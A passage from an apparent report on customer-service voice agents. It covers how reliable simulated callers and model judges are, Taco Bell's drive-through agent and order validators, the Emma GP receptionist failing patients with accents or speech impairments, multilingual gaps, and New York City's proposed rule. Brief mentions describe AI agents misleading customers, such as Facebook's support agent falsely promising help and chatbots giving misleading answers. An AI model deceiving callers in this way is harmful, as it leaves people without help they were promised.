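Simulated callers also make mistakes. They caused 14 of the 91 failures that Ray and colleagues examined. In EVA-Bench, automatic checks found that the caller had departed from its instructions or misspoken in 12% of the conversations with four of the systems, and the software reran those conversations. Meyer and colleagues excluded 305 calls because the caller skipped a request, gave away a detail too early or hung up.

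These mistakes affect some systems more than others. When Vapi's agent filled the silence during tool calls with short phrases, the caller often hung up, even though the caller's instructions were to wait. These hang-ups account for most of the 85 Vapi calls excluded because of the caller. The exclusions moved Vapi from last of fourteen systems to eleventh, but they left the top five in the same order and raised the overall completion rate only from 27.2% to 29.1%.

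A simulated caller that follows its instructions perfectly may still be unrealistic. In τ-Voice, the caller has a perfect memory and more patience than most people. It also reads the agent's transcript instead of listening, so it still gets the right code when the agent mispronounces one. The caller in EVA-Bench hears the agent but doesn't deliberately interrupt. Seven reviewers found 50 of its conversations realistic, all of them airline calls. These simplifications make the agents look better than they would with real callers.

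In Artificial Analysis' tests with human callers, GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 85.1% of tasks, compared with 38.8% on τ-Voice. However, the human callers' tasks were much simpler, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas, and the scoring covered only the final tool calls. The difference comes mostly from the tasks, so it isn't good evidence that τ-Voice's simulated callers are unfairly difficult.

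Results also depend heavily on the subject of the calls. In Bhosale and colleagues' test, one system's success rate ranged from 20% to 67% depending on the kind of company, although the software, scoring and types of conversation stayed the same. Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live had almost the same score on VAmoS Energy but very different scores on τ-Voice, where GPT-Live had a different model behind it. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but a company can't use any of them to predict its own success rate.

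### How far to trust a model as judge

All three experiments used language models to judge parts of a call. EVA-Bench and VAmoS Energy also tested how reliable their judges were. Bogavelli and colleagues measured agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between their judges and the annotators ranged from 0.78 to 0.85, and agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.74 to 0.83. By this measure, replacing one annotator with the model would make little difference.

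Meyer and colleagues compared a model with a program that looked for specific words and figures. On 744 narrow questions, such as whether the agent stated a particular amount, the two agreed 99.1% of the time. The program confused postcodes with quantities, and the model sometimes missed a sentence. A later audit of 72 calls from twelve of the systems found no wrong verdicts. Among 116 calls that looked suspicious, the audit found 43 that the model had wrongly failed and only one that it had wrongly passed, so the model's errors mostly made the agents look worse than they were.

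Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) report much less encouraging results in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*. They had three people and two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, score 242 conversations between voice agents and customers of a shop or a phone company. The table shows average scores for the phone company conversations. The human column uses only one of the three people's scores.

| Measure | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
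|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Safe handling of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Reaching the caller's goal after mishearing | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The model judges agreed with human raters about efficiency but not about safety. The human raters gave much higher scores, which is hard to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the humans were stricter. Their own example suggests that the models were stricter, because the models sometimes marked an agent down for not finishing the job when it had correctly transferred a customer with a locked SIM card to a person. A company that used such a judge to improve its agent could end up training it not to transfer callers who need a person.

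The judges also gave agents too much credit for reaching the goal after a speech recognition error. They gave several times as much credit as people did, and roughly twice as much at the shop. This matters because misheard details cause so many failed calls.

The study has serious weaknesses. It compares averages, so it can't show how often a judge and a person agreed about the same call. One annotator's scores for the shop are identical in all three versions of the test, and some of the human scores for recall are above 1, which is impossible for a proportion. The annotators also disagreed with each other. In one set of phone-company calls, their average counts of the turns an agent needed to recover from an error were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. Still, all three gave the phone company's agents far higher safety scores than the models did, so that gap doesn't depend on one person's opinion.

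Some of the difference between these studies probably comes from how precisely the researchers defined the question. Bogavelli and colleagues refined their judges' instructions on test conversations before using them. When Meyer and colleagues replaced general descriptions with explicit checks and gave the model the relevant part of the call, its verdicts matched the program's on 85 of 88 calls, up from 76.

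For the refund call, a judge should therefore get questions such as "Did the agent state the $120 before the customer accepted store credit?" instead of "Did the agent handle the credit safely?" The judge's instructions also have to specify when a transfer to a supervisor is the right outcome. Even then, the shop should have people grade a sample of the same calls, including some in which the agent misheard the customer and some that ended in a transfer.

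## Taco Bell's drive-through: order limits and human takeover

Simulated callers mostly cooperate, but some real customers try to break a voice agent for fun. Taco Bell has had such customers at its drive-throughs, where a voice agent takes orders.

By July 2024, Taco Bell had tested voice ordering at more than 100 restaurants in 13 states, according to Engadget's *Taco Bell will add voice AI ordering to hundreds of drive-thrus*. Its parent company, Yum Brands, planned to add hundreds more that year. Morris (2024) reported in *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* that Yum was already considering other countries.

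By August 2025, Taco Bell's voice agents were in more than 500 restaurants and had taken over two million orders. eWeek's *Taco Bell Scales Back AI Plans as Drive-Through Tech Faces Problems* (2025) describes two viral clips. In one, a customer asked for "18,000 cups of water, please" and appeared to crash the system. In the other, a man ordered a soda and the agent kept repeating, "And what will you drink with that?" Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal that the system "sometimes lets me down" and acknowledged that a person might do better at some busy restaurants. The company slowed the system's expansion.

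In July 2026, Taco Bell announced that a voice agent from Omilia, a supplier it had worked with since 2023, was in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states. Restaurant Dive reports that Yum had also developed an agent with the chipmaker Nvidia, and that this agent went into about 500 restaurants in 2025. It isn't publicly clear whose agent took the water order, so the Omilia rollout doesn't show that the company had fixed the agent in the clips.

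Taco Bell says that ordering by voice agent is at least as fast as ordering from a person, and that employees stay longer at restaurants that use it (Fox Business, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*). Neither claim is evidence that customers get what they ordered. In October, Yum's chief legal officer, Erika Burkhardt, repeated the claim about employees staying longer and called the deployment "a learning process" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate*).

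### Putting the water order through a validator

An order-taker has one advantage over a refund agent, which is that everything it may sell is on a list. The language model turns speech into entries from that list, and ordinary code, called a validator, can check each entry before the order reaches the kitchen. For the water order, the model might produce `add_item(item="water cup", quantity=18000)`. With invented limits, the validator would then run these checks:

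```
1. Is the item on this restaurant's menu today?   yes -> pass
2. Is it in stock?                                yes -> pass
3. Is the combination of options allowed?         yes -> pass
4. Would the order contain more than 10 of it?    yes -> STOP
5. Would the order cost more than $200?           no  -> pass
```

Only the quantity limit stops the order for 18,000 cups of water. If the water is free, a price limit alone would let the order through. A price limit would be more useful against a mistake eWeek reports from McDonald's, where an earlier ordering system rang up hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets. The same system also added bacon to ice cream, the kind of error the third check is meant to prevent.

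The quantity limit has to apply to the whole order. Otherwise, a customer could get past it by repeatedly asking for ten cups. When the validator blocks a request, it should return the reason to the model so that the agent can say, "I can add up to ten waters. How many would you like?" Someone buying drinks for a football team may want forty, so the agent should bring in an employee if the customer insists.

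An order limit won't catch a believable mistake, such as ten tacos when the customer said two. In Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), one customer wanted chili instead of fries with a combo meal. The agent apparently kept the default fries, and the customer received and paid for an extra side. Every item was on the menu, so the validator would have passed the order unless it also required the customer to choose the side.

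Reading the order back before submitting it lets the customer object. Like a written confirmation, the read-back should come from the order record. Otherwise the agent might repeat "chili instead of fries" while the record contains both. A drive-through can also show the order on a screen, which a phone line can't. But in Intouch's main 2026 study of 13 chains, only 44.4% of visits had an order confirmation board. Including spoken read-backs, 85.3% had some form of confirmation.

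A strict validator can also cause a loop like the one with the soda. If the agent records the soda as a separate item, the meal still has no drink, so the validator rejects the meal as incomplete and the agent asks for a drink again. Taco Bell hasn't explained what happened, but this is a plausible cause. The software can detect such a loop by counting how often the agent asks for the same missing entry without the order changing. Comparing the wording of the questions would be less reliable, since a language model can ask the same thing in several ways. An employee should take over after the second failed attempt.

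Omilia says its agent adapts to each restaurant's menu, current stock and limited-time offers, which corresponds to the first two checks. Restaurant Dive and Fox Business don't mention quantity limits, read-backs or loop detection in their coverage of the 2026 expansion, so those parts of the example reflect general practice rather than Taco Bell's known design. Omilia also says its agent converses without hallucinations. A fixed menu can keep an agent from selling food that doesn't exist, but the agent can still mishear the order.

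### How a person takes over

In *Conversational AI Agents in Drive-Thrus*, Google researchers de Jong, Min and Lai studied how employees back up Google's own ordering agent. They visited three restaurants from two chains between November 2023 and December 2024, and interviewed 47 customers and 18 employees. Employees listened to each order through a headset and could switch on their microphone to speak to the customer. They stepped in when the agent made a mistake, the request was complicated or the customer preferred a person.

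Most customers liked the agent, including those whose orders needed an employee's help. The complaints came mainly from people who had to repeat some or all of their order. The screen told customers they could ask for a person, but not that an employee was already listening. De Jong and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged some customers to test the agent by ordering things the restaurant didn't sell. If so, telling customers that an employee is listening might discourage pranks like the water order, though the researchers didn't test this.

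Staff don't normally listen in on phone calls, so the software has to detect when a call needs a person. It should hand off the call immediately if the caller asks for a person or raises a topic the agent isn't allowed to handle, such as whether a dish is safe for someone with a peanut allergy. Repeated failures, as with the drink question, are also easy to detect by counting them.

Low confidence is harder to use. Many speech recognisers score how likely their transcript is to be right, and the developer sets a threshold below which the agent asks again or calls an employee. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong orders through but interrupts employees more often. The score also doesn't help when the recogniser accurately transcribes the wrong person, such as a passenger or a voice on the radio.

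The employee who takes over a phone call needs a short written note. For the customer with the late boots, it might read, "Order D4150, identity verified, delivered 38 days ago, refund refused, $120 credit offered, customer wants an exception." The software should take these facts from the order record and the log of tool calls, not from the model's summary. The note should also include anything the agent promised, so the employee doesn't unknowingly contradict it.

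Sometimes no employee is free to take over. The employees in Google's study said their restaurants were often understaffed, especially overnight. An ordering agent is most useful then, but it also has the least support. At a drive-through, the agent could keep the items it has confirmed and ask the customer to finish ordering at the window. On the phone, it could state the expected wait, or save the details and offer a callback. It shouldn't say that someone is coming until the phone system confirms it, or it will mislead callers as Facebook's support agent did.

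At eHealth, a US health insurance agency, a voice agent called Alice, made by Regal, handles only the start of the conversation. It prescreens callers who have Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65. Most of eHealth's customers call during an annual enrollment period of about 54 days (Vartabedian, 2026, *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*). Atul Kumar, who runs product and AI at eHealth, said these calls have "very strict rules about what you can and cannot say or do."

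Prescreening limits the agent to part of such a call. The agent can collect facts such as the caller's postcode and current plan, then leave a question like "Which plan should I choose?" to a person. But callers need people most during the few weeks when eHealth's employees are busiest. Collecting the facts beforehand should at least shorten each conversation. A high hand-off rate would be normal for an agent with this job, whereas at a drive-through it usually means the agent couldn't finish the order.

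### How often employees step in

In a study published in May 2025, Intouch Insight sent mystery shoppers, people paid to pose as ordinary customers, to drive-throughs and found that employees had to intervene in 22% of orders led by a voice agent. The rates were 33% at Wendy's, 30% at Taco Bell and 3% at Bojangles, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*, an article that favours Hi Auto, the supplier of Bojangles' agent. The study covered 120 visits, and these percentages fit 40 visits per chain, so the 3% probably represents a single order. The gap between Bojangles and the other two chains is too large to be chance, but Bojangles' true rate could be several times higher than 3%.

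Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) covered another 120 visits that summer. The agent took the whole order in 72% of them, passed it to an employee in 21% and only greeted the customer in 7%. Employees mostly took over because the agent couldn't handle a special request, answer a question or deal with an item that had run out. Customers received the right food in 95% of the orders that employees took over and 81% of those the agent handled alone. Employees took over only about 25 orders, so the difference could be chance. But they probably got the harder orders, so the comparison may understate how much more accurate they were.

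In summer 2026, shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice agents. The agent took at least part of the order in 92 visits and finished it in 77, which is 64% of all visits and 84% of the orders it began. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites a QSR Magazine report on mystery shopping at the same three chains, in which agents completed 40% of orders without help, double the previous year's rate. That 40% is lower than both percentages above and Intouch's 72% for 2025, so the magazine may have used a stricter definition of a completed order.

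Intouch also reports that order accuracy at these restaurants rose from 82.5% to 90.8% in a year. The new figure equals 109 correct orders out of 120, so it seems to include the 28 visits in which the agent took none of the order. It also counts the kitchen's mistakes, because shoppers check the food they receive. The figure is therefore a poor measure of the agent's accuracy, though a reasonable one of the restaurant's.

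The companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Checkers and Rally's, a burger chain, began testing voice agents in 2021 (Detwiler, 2023). It said that over 98% of orders in an early trial needed only "minimal intervention" (Foodservice Equipment Reports, *Checkers and Rally's To Put AI Tech in the Drive-Thru*). In December 2026, PYMNTS reported that the chain's agent takes 1.1 million orders a month and that the share needing an employee has halved since January, which could mean a fall from 20% to 10% or from 4% to 2%. The chain's supplier, Hi Auto (2026), has announced that their partnership will extend to 2030 and expand to more than 360 drive-throughs.

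Bojangles reports a 98% "success rate" on more than a million orders a week, according to QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026). At that rate, about 20,000 orders a week would be unsuccessful. McDonald's ended its trial with IBM in 2024 and plans to introduce a new agent, Archy, in the United States from 2027. It describes Archy as more than 90% accurate, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). The wider system will also weigh bags before they reach customers, which could catch a missing burger but not an order the agent misheard.

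| Source of the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intouch, May 2025 | Orders led by an agent in which an employee intervened | 22% |
| Intouch, summer 2025 | Visits in which the agent began the order and an employee took over | 21% |
| Intouch, summer 2026 | Orders the agent began but didn't finish | 16% (15 of 92) |
| Checkers and Rally's, early trial | Orders completed with "minimal intervention" | Over 98% |
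| Checkers and Rally's, December 2026 | Change since January in orders needing an employee | Down by half |
| Bojangles, October 2026 | "Success rate" | 98% |
| McDonald's, September 2026 | Accuracy of the agent | Above 90% |

One company might count an intervention whenever an employee speaks, even to say that the chicken has run out, while another might count only orders that an employee takes over completely. Mystery shoppers miss any correction that an employee makes silently on the till. An intervention rate can also fall just because employees are too busy to listen. In 2026, nearly three in ten of Intouch's shoppers had to repeat part of their order, which an intervention rate doesn't measure.

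Companies could make their figures comparable by counting every customer the agent greets. They would then report how many orders the agent completed correctly without help, how many orders an employee took over and why, and how many customers drove away without ordering.

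## AI receptionists at UK doctors' surgeries and unequal treatment by voice

An employee at the window can take the order when a drive-through agent can't understand a customer, but a patient who phones a doctor may have nobody nearby to take over. In August 2026, patients in South Yorkshire, in northern England, said an automated receptionist called Emma could not understand them.

Emma is a voice agent from the British company QuantumLoopAI that answers the phone at GP surgeries, the local practices where most people in Britain see a doctor. NDTV reports that it takes calls for about a million patients. Healthwatch Doncaster, part of a network of local bodies that collect patients' views, describes how it works in *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026). Emma picks up immediately, asks why the patient is calling, usually takes a name, date of birth and address, and sends the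 surgery a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what happens next.

### What patients, surgeries and the supplier said

The most common complaint was that Emma struggled with Yorkshire accents. One patient called four times and could not make Emma understand her answers. Another was in serious pain and needed to be seen that day, but the system kept repeating itself. It eventually told her to go to a hospital emergency department, and she hung up in tears. A patient quoted in *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) gave up without booking an appointment. Others went to the surgery in person.

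Healthwatch Doncaster warns that people mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong, so these complaints can't show how often Emma fails. However, each problem in its report came from more than one person and more than one surgery. Many patients, especially younger ones, preferred Emma to waiting in a phone queue. Kym Gleeson, who manages the neighbouring Healthwatch Rotherham, also said Emma had sped up call handling overall, according to Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026).

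News reports also described a woman who could not book an appointment through an AI receptionist after a stroke. She was 71 and tried five times, according to *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026). The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* adds that the stroke had left her speech fragmented and weakened her right side. The system asked her not to use speakerphone, which she needed because she could hold the phone with only one hand. She moved to another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the system.

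The Next Web places the patient's surgery in South Yorkshire and treats the system as Emma, so her case very probably involves the same product as the complaints about accents. The article doesn't name the surgery, and at least two in the area have turned Emma off, so the patient's case can't be matched to either. Healthwatch Rotherham separately found that Emma responds poorly to people with speech impediments, which suggests that other patients were affected too.

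QuantumLoopAI replied that it had trained Emma on a wide range of accents and that Emma supports 17 languages besides English. It said Emma transfers a call to reception when it can't understand the patient, and that callers can ask for a person at any time. It also said more than 90% of callers had noticed a better service. But if 5% of a surgery's callers had accents or impairments that Emma couldn't handle, it could fail all of them and the figure could still be above 90%.

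Whether patients get the transfer they are promised also depends on the surgery's settings. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that each surgery can adjust how many times a patient has to ask before reaching a person. Patients who say they have no smartphone or internet are transferred automatically only if the surgery has set the system up that way, and most surgeries had never thought to check.

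Surgeries had different experiences with the same technology. One adopted Emma because patients' main complaint was that they couldn't get through by phone, and still uses it successfully. Early on, when staff morale "went through the floor", a practice manager in Barnsley wanted to stop, but after six months she said she would do it again. A surgery in Sheffield gave up using the system.

Another surgery adopted Emma because it couldn't keep its receptionists. Patients who couldn't use the system queued outside before 8am and took the same-day appointments, so none were left for people who had waited on the phone. Patients blamed the receptionists, and the surgery stopped booking same-day appointments in person, which removed the only route that had worked for people who couldn't manage the phone. The surgery has since turned Emma off, but it still has trouble keeping staff.

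The problem also occurs outside Yorkshire. Digital Watch's *AI receptionist begins work at UK GP surgery* mentions patients in North Lincolnshire who said Emma got dates of birth wrong. The journalist Rory Cellan-Jones, in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, explains why his surgery in West London, Gordon House, is ending its contract. Emma once wrote the name Peter as "Pizza". When a patient asked for medication, it didn't ask which one, so a receptionist had to call back.

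### Three ways to treat callers unequally

A voice agent can discriminate in at least three ways. It can say something abusive about a group of people, it can understand some callers less well than others, or it can understand two callers equally well and still treat them differently because of how they sound.

A toxicity filter can catch only abusive language. When an agent fails to understand a caller, it typically asks something like "Sorry, could you spell that for me?" The question is polite, but it becomes harmful when one patient hears it six times and another never does. A filter that checks each reply or call separately can't detect this difference because it doesn't compare patients.

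Unequal treatment is even harder to detect. Suppose two patients say, "I've had stomach pain since last night," and the agent marks one request as urgent and the other as routine because the second patient sounds younger or calmer. Each call may look acceptable on its own, and a grounding check might pass both because each summary accurately records what the patient said.

The complaints Healthwatch Doncaster describes are about speech recognition and getting through to a person. None is about Emma insulting anyone, or understanding a patient but giving a worse answer because of their voice. The risk of unequal answers would grow if surgeries let the agent decide how urgent a request is. QuantumLoopAI says Emma doesn't make clinical decisions, and at Gordon House it only asked the questions on the surgery's online form. But *EMMA AI*, QuantumLoop Technologies' listing for public-sector buyers,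 includes "automated triage and acuity assessment" among the product's features, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care.

The language model in a cascade can't react to pitch or accent directly, but it may still react to dialect words, a name, or mistakes the recogniser makes more often with some speakers. A speech-to-speech model could treat two callers differently even if they used the same words. Emma's listing mentions real-time transcription, which fits a cascade but doesn't prove Emma uses one.

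To test for different treatment, a developer can have several voices read the same request and compare the agent's decisions. Only one feature of the voice, such as accent or age, should change at a time. The developer has to check that the agent recorded the same details from every voice, because a mishearing could be mistaken for prejudice. Models give varying answers to the same request, so a few calls aren't enough. If an agent marked a request as urgent in 80% of calls with one voice and 70% with another, the developer would need about 300 calls with each voice to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

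The accent results from τ-Voice and EVA-Bench don't show whether agents treat callers unequally because of their voices, since completion rates alone can't distinguish a caller the agent misheard from one it understood but treated worse.

Ordinary code can prevent some differences in treatment. If the shoe shop's software calculates the 30-day refund limit from the delivery record, the answer can't depend on the customer's accent. Any step left to the model's judgment, such as whether to offer a transfer to a supervisor, still needs testing.

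### How small recognition gaps grow

A modest difference in recognition can become a large difference in who gets through. Suppose the agent needs three details to find a patient's record, such as a name, date of birth and postcode. It recognises each detail correctly 95% of the time for one group of patients and 85% for another. If the errors are independent, the shares who pass at the first attempt are

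0.95³ ≈ 86% and 0.85³ ≈ 61%

A ten-point gap in recognising each detail becomes a gap of about 24 points in passing the check. In the first group, 14 in every 100 patients fail, compared with 39 in the second.

If each attempt were independent, asking again for any detail that was wrong would let the agent get 99.75% of details right within two attempts for the first group and 97.75% for the second, so about 99% and 93% of patients would pass. But a recogniser that mishears a name because of the caller's accent will probably mishear it again. In the worst case, it repeats every mistake and the second group's pass rate stays at 61%.

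The problem would barely show in an average over all callers. If the second group made up a tenth of patients, the overall pass rate would be about 83%, only two or three points below the first group's rate.

Some speech impairments could also cause trouble before recognition begins. Someone who stammers or speaks in fragments may pause in the middle of an answer, and the turn detector may cut them off. STAMMA, a UK charity for people who stammer, polled more than 6,000 adults in 2023 and found that 1.8% said they stammer. It estimates that this is 75 adult patients at the average surgery. A longer wait before each reply should help these patients.

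### τ-Multilingual and differences between languages

Callers' languages can also affect how well an agent serves them. Healthwatch Doncaster calls Emma's ability to use other languages the biggest opportunity it found, because patients could describe their symptoms directly instead of relying on a relative to call. At one surgery, nobody knew whether anyone had used the feature.

*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) adapted τ-Voice to test how well agents work in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin as well as English. It used 150 customer-service tasks, divided equally among a shop, an airline and a phone company. The tasks stayed the same across languages, but native speakers of each language reviewed the simulated callers' voices, names and ways of speaking. Five voice-agent configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, handled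 4,500 calls in total.

The voice agents' completion rates in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were within 3.2 percentage points of their English rate, but they were 14.7 points lower in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin. Two text systems completed 82.0% of the Korean tasks, compared with 40.9% for the voice agents, so most of the tasks could be done in Korean. The text systems used different models, so speech may not account for the whole gap.

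Much of the loss occurred during the identity check. The OpenAI and Google agents found the customer's exact record in 81% to 85% of English calls, 60% to 74% of Mandarin calls and 26% to 56% of Korean calls. One cause was that Korean and Chinese speakers give their family name first, but the agents often entered it as the given name. A perfect transcript wouldn't prevent this mistake. A developer could label the two fields clearly and have the agent ask, "Which is your family name?"

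The agents' conversational problems also varied by language. In 46.3% of Korean calls, they replied late, failed to reply or kept talking when the caller interrupted, compared with 27.8% of English calls. In Mandarin, they talked over the caller in 90.9% of calls, compared with 78.0% of English calls.

Ray and colleagues ran 30 of the shop's tasks with customers' names stored in their original script instead of Roman letters. The completion rate for OpenAI's model rose from 36.7% to 53.3% in Mandarin but fell from 63.3% to 36.7% in Hindi. The change made no difference to Google's model in either language. Thirty tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but a company would be unwise to assume that a fix for one language will help another.

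The choice of model may matter as much as the language. xAI's Grok completed the most tasks in every language, averaging 75.1%, with a gap of only 8.7 points between its best and worst languages. But its calls lasted almost 25 minutes on average, compared with 12 to 14 minutes for the others. It also made more speech errors, such as mispronouncing words or reading out punctuation.

Some agents mixed formal and informal address in Portuguese, left out respectful forms in Hindi and Korean, and used unsuitable titles in Mandarin. In Hindi and Portuguese, more than a quarter of the calls or remarks checked for grammatical gender contained an error, including errors in how the agent addressed the caller. Callers may find such language disrespectful even though it contains no insult for a filter to catch.

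Ray and colleagues don't rank the languages, because each test used different voices and caller personalities. They also didn't compare accents, ages or speech impairments within a language. The results are good evidence that an agent can work in English and fail in another language it supports, but not that Korean is inherently harder for voice agents. None of the results come from Emma, so surgeries would need to test the languages their own patients speak.

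### Spelling, keypads and other channels

Spelling details aloud and reading them back improved accuracy in τ-Elicitation, but many failures remained and calls took longer. The extra work also falls mainly on callers the agent already struggles to understand.

Emma sometimes asks patients to spell words with the phonetic alphabet, as in "M for Mike". This is useful because a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong prescription. But Healthwatch Doncaster points out that few patients know the alphabet and most can't spell their medication. The patients most likely to be asked are those with strong local accents or names that are uncommon in English. For a medicine, once the patient has passed the identity check, the software could instead search their existing prescriptions for similar names and have a member of staff confirm the choice.

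Accepting names that sound similar also has limits. VAmoS Energy's identity check used Soundex, which would accept "Kathryn" for "Katherine" but would still reject "Pizza" for "Peter", because the consonants after the P are too different.

Keypad entry avoids speech recognition for dates and numbers. In the earlier example, if every patient typed their date of birth correctly, the pass rates would rise from 86% and 61% to about 90% and 72%. The gap would shrink from 24 points to 18 but wouldn't disappear, because the agent would still have to recognise the name and postcode. Keypads are difficult for some people, including those with limited use of their hands, so typing should be optional. The agent would also have to allow speakerphone, because someone in the stroke patient's position might be unable to hold the phone and type.

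Another way to contact the surgery helps only patients who can use it. Gordon House moved its online form to the top of its website, which should free receptionists to answer calls from people who can't use the form, but the form itself doesn't help someone without internet access. NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) advises surgeries to keep other routes open for patients with disabilities, language barriers or little confidence with technology. The surgery that closed its front desk to same-day bookings is an example of what can happen when one of those routes is removed.

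### Reaching a person early

A quick transfer to a person is the most dependable remedy when the agent repeatedly fails to understand a patient. The surgery doesn't have to work out whether the cause is an accent, a stammer or a bad line. The number of failed attempts should carry over between calls. Otherwise, a patient who hangs up and tries again has to start from the beginning, like the woman who called four times.

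Offering every caller a person can bring back the phone queues. Cellan-Jones reports that this happened at Gordon House after patients learned that they could reach a receptionist by refusing to speak to Emma. Many of those patients may have been frustrated with Emma for good reason, so making it harder to reach a person would only hide the failure. The surgery receives 350 to 400 calls a day. If 14% of callers failed the identity check, as in the better-recognised group above, transferring them all would still give reception a lot of work, at about 50 to 57 calls a day.

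Surgeries can also keep a list of phone numbers whose calls bypass Emma and always go to a person. Practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that this was one of their most valuable tools. Patients with a lasting speech impairment who are on the list don't have to try and fail to use Emma before each transfer. But hardly any patients know about the list, and some surgeries accept requests to join only by email or online form. A receptionist should be able to add someone during a call, and surgeries could offer the option to patients already recorded as needing help communicating. Health services in England have had to record and meet such needs since 2016, according to The Next Web.

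### Counting failures by group

A surgery can't use the number of calls Emma answers to judge whether these remedies work. QuantumLoop Technologies advertises that Emma answers every call instantly, with "zero missed patient contact", but the call from the patient who hung up in tears would count as a success by that measure. Healthwatch Doncaster says almost nobody counts the people who give up, and patients who change surgeries don't appear in the complaints figures.

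Emma's dashboard covers abandoned calls, repeat callers and patients' ages, according to its listing. A surgery could use these figures to check whether older patients give up or call back more often. The listing doesn't mention results by accent or speech impairment. The accessibility testing it describes covers features such as keyboard control and screen readers, which don't help someone speaking to Emma by phone.

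Surgeries would find it difficult to report results by accent because patients' records don't normally include it, and having software guess it from a voice would be intrusive and unreliable. A surgery could instead ask local volunteers with different accents and speech impairments to make the same set of test calls before launch and after each major update. For real calls, it could compare patients who have a recorded communication need with those who don't. The report should show how many people in each group reached the right outcome, how many attempts they needed and how many gave up. Looking only at completed calls would leave out the patients who had the most trouble.

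The surgeries where Emma worked well had put someone in charge of reading its output, reporting mistakes and checking that changes had worked. Healthwatch Doncaster describes this as realistically a full-time job. Those surgeries may also have been better staffed to begin with, which could partly explain why Emma worked well there. One practice manager said she could employ a full-time member of staff for the price of the system, and would personally prefer that.

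## New York City's proposed customer-service rule and the law on automated calls

Surgeries with an automated receptionist can choose how many times a patient has to ask before reaching a person. A proposed rule in New York City may limit that choice for companies that sell to consumers. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed the rule on 20 October 2026 against "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps customers busy without solving their problem or passing them to someone who can.

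The rule is not yet in force. The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, as Sundaram reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026). It is accepting comments until 18 December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). Samuel Levine, who runs the department, said the start date depends on how many comments arrive, and that companies will then have a transition period to change their systems.

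### Whom the rule would cover

Levine said the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based, so it would probably cover an online shoe shop that delivers to Brooklyn. It would cover customer-service systems in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. Brinsa explains in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026) that this includes old phone menus as well as voice agents, because the definition depends on how much of the communication is automated, not on whether the system uses AI.

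"Substantially all" may be hard to apply to systems that split a call between an automated agent and a person. eHealth's agent asks the opening questions and then hands the call to a person, who may do most of the talking. If the department judged each call as a whole, such a system might fall outside the rule even if some callers never got past the opening questions.

The department enforces the city's Consumer Protection Law, which forbids deceptive or unconscionable practices in the sale of consumer goods and services. It can already sue over deception, and it has sued the car-shopping site CarGurus partly over an allegedly misleading AI chatbot. But it can't challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has completed a lengthy rulemaking, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. A bill introduced on 12 November would let it act faster.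 The bill describes an unconscionable practice as one that unfairly exploits a customer's lack of knowledge or ability, or leaves a gross disparity between what the customer paid and what they received.

### What companies would have to do

The proposed rule would require a company to tell customers at the start of a conversation that they are not dealing with a person. Failing to disclose this clearly would itself be a deceptive practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

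The system would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner". According to Brinsa, a company that promises customer service could not repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them irrelevant or wrong answers. It is unclear whether a single wrong answer would break the rule. The city would have a much easier case against a company whose agent gave every caller the same invented refund deadline than against one whose agent made the mistake once.

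Another provision would stop companies from defending themselves by blaming technology, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. The provision would apply to every law and rule the department enforces, not only those on customer service.

Under the proposal, if a company uses an automated system and offers no way to reach a person, the city would presume a deceptive and unconscionable practice. The presumption is rebuttable, so the proposal doesn't flatly require companies to have people answer calls. The department would only have to show that customers had no way to reach a person, and the company would then have to show that it had treated them properly anyway. A company whose system solves nearly every problem customers bring might manage that. The shoe shop would find it much harder, because its own policy leaves exceptions to a supervisor.

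The expected route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue for a person and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, Brinsa writes, the company can choose from seven alternatives:

- the hours when staff are available
- a phone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
- an email address
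- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the answer

Some of the permitted alternatives are much less useful than others. For example, a company can tell someone who phones in the evening that staff work from nine to five, but the caller then has to phone again. The rule is therefore weaker than described in Gold's *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (2026), which says it would require companies to connect people to an employee quickly when a chatbot can't fulfil their request.

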